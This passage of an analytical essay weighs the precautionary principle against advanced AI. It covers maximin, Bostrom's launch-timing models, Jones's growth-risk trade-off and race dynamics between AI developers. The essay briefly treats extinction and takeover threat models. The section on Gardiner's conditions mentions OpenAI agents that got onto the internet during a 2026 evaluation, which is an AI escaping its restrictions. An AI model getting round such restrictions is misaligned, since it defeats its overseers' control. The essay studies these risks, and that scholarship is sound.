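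Steel objects that this makes the choice too easy. Hardly anyone would refuse a measure that required little sacrifice and was sure to prevent a catastrophe, and most real decisions involve painful trade-offs. He adds that several rules agree with maximin in the easy cases, so these cases do not show which rule to follow in harder ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example of Hansson's that shows how the rules can diverge. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about why. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the animals that drink there. The harm to the animals counts as a loss of 5, and the death of the lake as a loss of 12.

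| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people should do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. The rival rule of *minimax regret* is to minimise the largest gap between what people get and the best they could have got. The largest gap is 5 if they add iron, but 7 if they do nothing and only iron could have saved the lake, so under this rule they should add iron. Both rules have defenders who call them precautionary. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, concludes that no single rule captures the idea and that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better.

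Steel is right that Gardiner's rule settles few hard cases by itself. But the rule is less trivial than he suggests, because people often disagree about whether its conditions hold. Gardiner thinks they disagree about this in the case of climate change, where the dispute is partly about which outcomes are unacceptable.

### Steel's consistency test

Steel tries to answer Sunstein without limiting the principle to easy cases. He requires *consistency*, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Requiring a minimum of evidence before taking any precaution is not enough when the evidence that the precaution is itself dangerous also reaches that minimum. Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, Steel prefers the less costly. He also rejects any version of the principle that would let scientific uncertainty delay action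 forever.

Suppose a regulator adopts the standard that people should prevent any activity that some scientific evidence suggests could cause human extinction. The regulator then proposes a year of extra testing before companies train a more capable AI model. The proposal is consistent with the standard if there is no comparable evidence that a year of testing could cause extinction. A permanent worldwide ban is harder to judge. Someone might argue that it would leave humanity defenceless against engineered pandemics, and if the evidence for this were as good as the evidence about AI, the standard would rule out the ban too.

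The result of Steel's test depends heavily on how the regulator specifies the standard. A year of testing might delay a medicine that would have saved thousands of people. That delay could make the proposal inconsistent if the standard is "many deaths", but not if it mentions only extinction. Steel wants people to choose the version with care for each problem, so some of the disagreement will be about which version to choose. Even so, people who use the test must state a standard and apply it to their own proposals. One of Steel's examples is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preemptive war, precaution cannot justify one.

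### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

Nobody has reliable odds for an AI catastrophe, but that may not be enough to meet the condition about probabilities, because people could still agree on a range. If everyone put the chance of extinction between 1% and 25%, they would hardly need a worst-case rule, since even 1% amounts to 80 million expected deaths. In such cases, Sunstein recommends asking whether an option is worthwhile across the whole range. Gardiner's rule matters most to people who think the chance might be 10% or one in a billion and cannot say which is more likely. They could treat every probability as equally likely, but Sunstein calls this arbitrary because they have no reason to believe it.

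With a new technology, even the list of outcomes may be incomplete. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) groups everything unforeseen into one "residual" state and gives it a weight for how seriously to take it. One of the paper's rules favors the safe option if its advantage in the residual state, multiplied by that weight, exceeds the risky option's advantage in all the foreseen states. The rule states precisely what optimists and pessimists disagree about, but somebody still has to choose the weight.

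The condition on gains is the most contested. Gardiner's rule applies to people who care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and many advocates of AI care a great deal. They expect it to cure diseases and make people far richer, and Nick Bostrom has estimated that the benefits could justify a considerable risk. Sunstein warns that regulators who remove the worst case may also remove "miracles". A patient whom only AI could cure in time does not regard life without it as an acceptable minimum. If the choice is between building advanced AI and never building it, the condition is not met.

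The condition comes closer to holding if the choice is between building AI soon and building it later with more testing. Waiting then only delays the benefits, although people who die in the meantime may miss them entirely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction is the best candidate. But people accept small risks of their own death for modest benefits, so a defender of this view must explain why humanity should never accept a small risk of extinction in return for some benefit.

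In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) offers a way to be cautious while still counting the gains. On her theory, a reasonable person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future transformed by AI is worth 100, and a future without it is certain to be worth 85. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected value of building AI is 100*p*. A cautious person could replace *p* with *p*², which makes the gamble worth 100*p*².

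Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent risk puts *p* between 0.75 and 0.9. The expected value of building AI is then between 75 and 90, which could be above or below the 85 assigned to the future without AI. On the cautious weighting, building AI is worth between 56 and 81, so the future without it is better throughout the range. If that future were worth only 50, building AI would be better throughout the range, even on the cautious weighting. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much there is to gain from AI, which is why a person in a poor country or in hospital might reasonably disagree with a healthy professor.

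Buchak also argues that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitude to risk should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She wrote about climate policy, but the makers of a powerful AI model also choose for billions of people whose attitudes they do not know. Her method still needs at least a rough range of probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) therefore defends the precautionary principle by appealing to caution about bad outcomes rather than to a dislike of unknown odds.

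Extinction is intolerable, but maximin favours restraint only if the worst outcome of restraint is better. Even if nobody launches the new technology, people still face a background hazard each year. If a pandemic or nuclear war could wipe out humanity without advanced AI, both choices have the same worst outcome, and maximin favours neither. An advocate of restraint can reply that extinction from these other causes is less credible than extinction from AI. That may be true, but it is a judgement about likelihood, and maximin was supposed to work without such judgements.

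People disagree about whether the threat is realistic. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed an AI safety bill in California in 2024, said that the bill's nightmare scenarios had "no basis in reality". Ethics Unwrapped is less dismissive, but doubts that the evidence is good enough to trigger the principle. But a threat can be credible without being likely. In the philosopher David Resnik's version of the principle, a threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, for instance because it is coherent or resembles known cases. The OpenAI agents that got onto the internet during an evaluation in 2026 make it more plausible that an AI could get around restrictions, but they are much weaker evidence that one could kill everybody.

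Gardiner's rule therefore gives little support to a permanent ban on advanced AI. It better supports testing and slower development, provided that these would reduce the danger without depriving people of most of the benefits.

### Who should carry the burden of proof?

Under the Wingspread Statement, the people who want to go ahead must make the case for safety. The philosopher Max More proposed the reverse. He drafted what he called the proactionary principle in 2004 and revised it the next year, according to technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium. The Extropy Institute's *The Proactionary Principle* starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and concludes that "The burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures".

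Max More wants people to judge risks by the available science rather than popular perception, to count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, and to choose measures in proportion to the probability and size of the effects. A fuller text of *The Proactionary Principle* divides the principle into nine components, including an objective process for making decisions. Much of this resembles the European Commission's guidelines, but the two approaches differ mainly on what to do when evidence is missing.

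What people stand to gain or lose affects how much evidence they demand. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) discuss fossil fuel companies that receive the profits from production but do not bear the full cost of contamination. Such a company would rather act and fix problems along the way, while people who drink the local water would prefer to wait.

It makes sense to expect developers to produce the evidence about safety, even if regulators later have to justify a ban, partly because developers have the information. A company can test its own model in ways that outsiders cannot, and METR's reviewers could examine only what Anthropic chose to share. Drug companies in the United States must already give regulators evidence that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

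But as Sunstein notes, everything depends on what the people with the burden must show. Nobody can prove that a product is perfectly safe, so a rule that required such proof would stop every invention. Under More's rule, critics must prove that a new kind of technology is dangerous, which they may be unable to do until it has hurt someone, and after an extinction nobody would be left to examine the proof. His rule is still reasonable for technologies whose mistakes people can notice and correct, such as a photo-editing app. The case for putting the burden on developers grows stronger as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse.

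Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm would justify more research, stronger evidence would justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence would justify controls.

### Recent arguments about AI

The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to take precautions against extinction by AI. In their view, precaution has become a general principle of international law and now covers existential dangers as well as environmental ones. They combine this principle with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. They conclude that states must regulate AI even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

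The legal premise is disputed. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires, and in 2002 the American official John Graham said that his government considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn". Even if the duty exists, it requires states to address the danger but does not specify which measures they should take.

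In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions on precautionary grounds the goal of building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with flexible abilities across many subjects. He notes that horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten themselves. He infers that even a well-behaved general AI might share this tendency. But humans are only one case, and an AI built by engineers need not share the history or weaknesses of a species. Klotz also accepts that intelligence can be valuable for reasons other than survival, so people could still think it worth some danger.

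Other philosophers and lawyers worry about harm to AI systems themselves, in case some are conscious. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends giving limited legal agency to systems that pursue goals, model themselves and respond to norms, because nobody can rule out that they matter morally. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) also appeals to precaution but concludes that people should put reducing risks to human society first. Sunstein's objection applies to this disagreement because each side is trying to avoid a different mistake.

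A common compromise is to take fairly modest steps to protect an AI system once the probability that it can suffer passes some threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) objects that researchers cannot say with confidence whether a system has passed the threshold, because they disagree on what would count as a sign of consciousness and on whether the signs they use for animals apply to machines.

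## How fast to go: the costs of haste and of delay

Gardiner's rule favours building AI later, after more testing, provided that people lose little by waiting. Nick Bostrom thinks they would lose a great deal, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to save most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he therefore looks for the launch date that would be best for people now alive. If developers launch too early, the AI may kill everyone, but if they wait too long, many people will have died of cancer or old age in the meantime.

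Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, where other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced coronary disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation he can expect to live only a few more months. It can make sense for him to accept a large risk, or to wait a little for a better surgeon, but not to wait indefinitely.

The comparison with surgery fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Everyone now alive will die unless medicine changes radically, but new generations will be born, and humanity might last a very long time without superintelligence. A patient also chooses to risk only his own life, whereas a failed attempt at superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

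### Launching now or never

Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07% a year and implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

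(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

In the general version, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. Launching improves people's prospects if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀·*m*₁)/(*q*₁·*m*₀).

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life and made it no better, the cut-off would be about 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the cut-off would be about 67%.

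The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life thirteen centuries from now as much as one lived next year. Economists often give less weight to benefits further in the future, and Bostrom does the same in his later calculations, usually discounting them by 3% a year. At that rate, and with no improvement in the quality of life, the cut-off falls from 97% to about 44%. That is still more than twenty times the 2% that Scott Aaronson said he would accept.

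### Choosing a date

Developers could also launch later, when researchers have made the AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year and calculates which delay would maximise life expectancy. These are some of his results, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
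| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Slow progress and very fast progress on AI safety both favour short waits. If researchers learn almost nothing from an extra year, people die during that year for little benefit. If they learn very quickly, the AI is soon safe enough. Progress between these extremes favours the longest waits when the initial risk is high.

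A launch can be safe enough to go ahead and still be dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best launch date is about nine years away, and the launch would then still have a 19% chance of killing everyone.

The best wait depends much more on Bostrom's other assumptions when progress on safety is slow. For the same 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if he discounts the future, falls to 6.7 if he also makes life after the launch twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if he then adds some aversion to risk. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same three changes take the best wait from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years.

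Bostrom also assumes quite mild risk aversion. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He bases his assumption on research into how people value extra years of life. But someone that risk-averse would still accept the toss for a little over two and a half times as much life, adjusted for discounting and quality, and many people would refuse that too.

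### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's more elaborate models have two stages. In the first, nobody has yet built superintelligence, and safety researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, developers have built it but have not yet released it widely. He expects a burst of progress at the start of the second stage, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. In a typical example, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

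Most of the benefit of waiting therefore comes early in the second stage, so Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system already existed and had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If it were five years away, developers would ideally skip those five years, if they could, and then pause for 1.3 years.

The case for hurrying through the first stage assumes the burst of progress will happen. Researchers already have very capable models to study, yet METR's reviewers still had little confidence in Anthropic's methods for detecting danger in them. The pause may also be hard to carry out. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use its lead for safety work, since that needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates the lead at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his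 models. If developers hurry through the first stage and then cannot slow down, they take the risks of haste without gaining the time for safety work that the pause was meant to provide.

Bostrom also considers developers who do not know how dangerous the system is but can test it. In this model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so it usually passes. Even such crude tests help, because developers can launch after a run of passes and wait after a run of failures. In one scenario, testing moves the average launch from 1.5 years to 3 years after the system exists and reduces the average risk from 15% to 11.5%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years and slightly increases the risk. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

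He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. People might pause too early, decide it was pointless, and refuse to pause later when it mattered. Development might move to secret military programmes. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, since each time the deadline arrived, the people in charge would be a new group who were healthy and could wait longer. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replies that many of these harms would come from a pause that failed. That is true, but anybody who campaigns for a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail.

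### Which deaths count

A simplified model, offered only as an illustration, shows where much of the disagreement about timing comes from. Suppose that a launch today has a probability *p*₀ of catastrophe and that this risk falls at a rate *k*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀·exp(−*kt*). Suppose also that until the launch, people or humanity face a constant background hazard of *m* a year. The chance of surviving until the launch and then surviving the launch itself is

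exp(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*₀·exp(−*kt*)).

Waiting a little longer makes the first factor smaller and the second larger. The best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *k*), because the two effects then balance. If the risk is already below that level, it is best to launch immediately.

Let *p*₀ be 50% and *k* be 10% a year. The best date then depends entirely on the background hazard.

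| What the hazard measures | *m* per year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 20% | About 9 years |
| Individual deaths, at the present world rate | 0.8% | 7% | About 19 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | About 39 years |

Two people could agree completely about how dangerous AI is and how quickly researchers can make it safer, and still disagree about whether to wait 9 years or 39 before launching it. The one who would launch sooner counts each death from cancer or old age as a loss that an earlier launch might have prevented. The other considers only whether humanity survives, which ordinary deaths don't threaten as long as people keep having children.

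The middle row is a problem for Bostrom on his own terms. He gets 2.5% by assuming that a person with 40 years left has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. But most people die old, and the world's population is fairly young. The 170,000 deaths a day he cites come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the people alive. At that rate the best wait is twice as long as at 2.5%, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. The true figure is probably a little under 19 years, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

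The last row is also uncertain because nobody knows how likely humanity is to die out from other causes. If engineered pandemics and nuclear war together posed a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best wait would be 17 years instead of 39. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses the same reasoning to argue that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total danger only if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others. Someone who cares about the distant future may therefore still want to hurry if they fear the other dangers enough.

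### Objections to the timing paper

In a footnote, Bostrom says his probability of catastrophe can also be read as the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* draws an ugly conclusion from this. If a superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years, the average person would get 42 years, more than the present 40. In the now-or-never calculation, this outcome is just as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone, and both are better than never launching.

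Bostrom answers that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models allow for the declining value of extra years. He adds that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that the lottery would leave winners and losers terribly unequal. His first answer is fair. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress applies well to a government that declines to ban AI, but less well to a company that launches an AI knowing the odds. The commenter also points out that anybody who cares at all about later generations should think the gamble worse than the massacre, since the massacre's survivors, 3% of humanity or 240 million people, could have descendants.

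Even slight concern for future generations makes a large difference to the timing. The same commenter rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait for the living is 8 months, which gives them 1,120 expected years. If they accept about 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, which lowers the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%. Few people who believed these numbers would probably refuse that exchange.

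Bostrom says that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks of it as one of several ethical theories that share the votes in a "moral parliament", and he wanted to work out how it would vote. He also observes that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who may live in future millennia. Another commenter supports him by citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. But the model assumes complete indifference to whether future generations exist, and people can care less about those generations than about their own without being indifferent.

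It also leaves out much of what living people want for themselves. Jan Kulveit, another critic in the same discussion, mentions wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replies that concern for children is a reason to launch later but concern for elderly parents is a reason to launch earlier, so the two may roughly cancel out. On understanding the world, he says that most technology is already a black box to most people, and that AI might explain it better. He leaves the wish that the world not end for a separate analysis, although it conflicts most directly with the gamble.

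Other commenters object that the model treats death as the worst outcome. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might let them keep everybody else in permanent servitude, and living longer would then make things worse. Ordinary medicine could also weaken the case for speed. Bostrom calculates that if death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 a year before the launch, the best pause in one 50% risk scenario would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his critics reasonably complain that he should have tried, given how much else he calculates.

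In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström objects to Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people. Bostrom spent much of his career arguing for the importance of the distant future, but he now leaves that subject for later work, and Häggström fears nobody will be alive to read it. Häggström also thinks that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalism to overrule them for their own good, and he is shocked that Bostrom says nothing about their consent.

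Philosophers often work out the implications of a view they do not hold, and Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. But he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding "on the person-affecting view", and his slogan about sailing quickly into harbor sounds like advice. Häggström is right to worry about how people in a hurry will read Bostrom. But Häggström's claim about what ordinary people would accept is a guess, and some might refuse because they do not believe anyone could live to 1,000.

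Old and seriously ill people have more reason than others to want an early launch, since they may not live to see a later one. Bostrom argues that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should therefore hurry more. That argument is strongest for a dying patient with no younger relatives, and weaker for a grandmother who puts her grandchildren's safety ahead of an early launch.

### Astronomical waste

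Bostrom gave very different advice in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He argued that each year of delay in settling space prevents an enormous number of possible lives, which seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible, but that extinction would prevent all of them, and the universe will remain habitable for billions of years. The 2003 paper takes the impersonal view, while the 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view.

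*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes several replies to the 2003 argument. One is that nobody would accept a terrible war today because of a calculation about its effects over the next billion years, since people can barely predict the effects of housing policy over twenty years. Another is that, while an asteroid might leave the Earth lifeless, an AI that destroyed humanity could build a civilisation of its own and settle the stars. If that civilisation had moral value, the catastrophe would be the death of eight billion people but not the loss of the whole future.

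The asteroid comparison shows that the astronomical numbers do not automatically favour caution, but it works only if the AI's civilisation would be worth having. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious or would care about anything good, and the essay is too quick to dismiss doubts about machine consciousness as confused. Extinction is an unusual case in predicting the distant future, because one can be fairly confident that it would be permanent.

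If only people alive today count, delay is worthwhile when it prevents more expected deaths than it causes. The essay's writer would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point. Rough arithmetic supports both judgements. The one-year delay would cause at most about 62 million deaths, if AI would have saved everyone who died that year, and prevent 800 million expected deaths. The ten-year delay would cause up to 620 million deaths and prevent 80 million expected deaths. By this measure, a year of delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

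The writer doubts that delay would achieve even that, because engineers made aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia safer by using them widely and correcting what went wrong. If so, *k* in the simplified model is close to zero unless people keep deploying the technology, and waiting gains nothing when *k* is zero. The history is accurate, but other engineers are still alive to investigate after a plane crash, which might not be true after an AI catastrophe. Developers can learn something about stronger AI models from using weaker ones, which is a reason to release capabilities gradually but not to go faster. One commenter on the essay notes that people find it harder to adapt when change is very quick.

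### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones studies the same choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), with money in place of extra years of life. In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year that people use it. Society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off and living on the gains. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. A year of life is worth about six times a year's spending at the start, and society should stop when it is worth ten times, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk.

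How long people should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra money adds less to well-being as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should run it for 40 years. They would end up about 55 times richer, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If the benefit of extra money falls somewhat faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken about a 4% risk of extinction. The results surprised Jones, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

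Most people in rich countries would probably not bet their lives on becoming 55 times richer, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth for them. It may be different for someone who cannot afford enough to eat. Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work that the tolerable risk also rises sharply if AI reduces mortality. In that case people are risking lives to save lives, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does.

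These models are also easy to get wrong. Houlden's "The AI Dilemma" (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses for safety research. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly stopped at the best of the nearby options without checking the rest. In the corrected version, some pauses were worthwhile after all.

Growth may also make people safer. In a 2020 paper that Bostrom describes, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that humanity is in a "time of perils": people can already build technologies that could destroy them, but are still too poor to pay for much protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the odds of long-term survival, even if it raised the danger for a while. This gives people who take the impersonal view a reason to favour speed, but only if societies spend their new wealth on safety before they spend it on something more dangerous.

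Spending on AI safety could start now. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its yearly income during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large, and Jones finds that spending 1% of national income a year on reducing it would usually be justified, even if only living people counted. In the simplified model, money that speeds up safety research raises *k*, which makes the AI safer without delaying it.

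### Differential development

Spending more on safety is one example of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production are fairly easy cases, because they protect people against both natural and engineered germs and are little use to anyone trying to cause a pandemic.

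Protective technologies are harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI. A commenter on *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* suggests speeding up specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general-purpose language models. The essay's writer replies that medicine needs other industries as well as scientific tools. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which depend on, among other things, plants that make liquid helium on a large scale. General-purpose AI agents could help build all of those industries, so the most useful systems are also the most dangerous.

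That is probably right about the largest benefits, but people could have some benefits without having all of them. A specialised tool that cures one common cancer would save many lives, which would also reduce the harm of waiting for superintelligence.

Developers may also use safety research as a reason to go faster. Suppose a company counts individual deaths at Bostrom's rate, so in the simplified model it launches once the risk of catastrophe falls to 20%. If the risk is now 40%, the company will wait about seven years. But if researchers make a discovery today that halves the risk, the company will launch immediately, and the chance of killing everyone will still be 20%.

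## Competition and the claim that someone else will build it

Calculations of the best launch date assume that someone can choose it. Developers often reply that no one can, because if a company waits a year to make its AI safer, a rival may launch first. If they are right, the argument that they are reckless could fail, either because no single developer has the option of slowing down or because the danger from rivals justifies a risk that would otherwise be indefensible.

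### How a race makes haste rational

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, presents an early model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

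The size of µ reflects how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The teams feel enmity, *e*, towards each other. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, so a team does not care who succeeds when *e* is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth *s*·*e*, so the expected gain is ε·*s*·*e*/µ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

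*s* = µ/(*e*·*n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety.

If two teams with µ and *e* both equal to 1 are completely safe, each has a 50% chance of building a working AI and there is no chance of disaster. If one team reduces its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its chance of building a working AI rises to about 53.6%. The other team's chance of winning falls to 40.5%, so it has a reason to cut corners too. They can keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5, when each has a 25% chance of building a working AI and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would have done better if neither had started. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the real AI industry.

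What the teams know about each other also matters. With µ still equal to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

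Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it takes large risks if the runner-up is close. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is more likely to be good enough to win without taking risks.

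In all these cases the most capable team wins. Every team takes safety risks to get ahead, but in equilibrium this makes the winner's AI more dangerous without changing which team wins.

This very simple model assumes that the teams choose once, cannot negotiate and know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. It also leaves out everyone else, so a choice that is rational for a team can still be terrible for the people it endangers. The teams also have some control over their enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest they could reduce by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging. A company has little reason to race if it would be nearly as happy to see a careful rival succeed.

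### "My restraint would change nothing"

The simplest excuse is that if one developer doesn't build the technology, another will. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race to superintelligence because he believes it would happen without him.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of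 the harm to every villager, which adds up to one lunch.

The bandit story covers harms that build up from many small contributions, but not replacement, where another bandit would take any bean the first one left. Glover treated replacement as a separate excuse, which is harder to answer for someone who judges acts only by their results. But most people would not excuse a hired killer because his employer had a second one waiting, and he is still a murderer even if the victim would have died anyway.

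Even on its own terms, the excuse needs strong evidence that someone else would build much the same thing at about the same time, and that nobody would respond to the developer's restraint. The treaty proposal that mentions Musk estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A single company would gain less time by pausing alone, but any gain could still matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Anyone who accepts this cannot easily dismiss a delay of a few months.

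The two-team race also gives a reason to doubt the excuse, which is weaker against a demand to be somewhat more careful than against a demand to quit. Suppose both teams are at the equilibrium, with safety at 0.5, and one alone raises its safety to 0.6. Its chance of success falls only from 25% to 24.3%, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 46%. At an equilibrium, cutting slightly more or fewer corners hardly affects a team's own prospects, so a little extra safety barely hurts the team and makes everyone else safer. Much more restraint is a worse trade-off. If the team became completely safe on its own, it would win only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster would still be about 44%.

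### "A worse actor would take my place"

Other developers say that their restraint would make things worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with far more zeal. Williams thought utilitarians would tell George to take the job, overlooking how much a person's own commitments matter.

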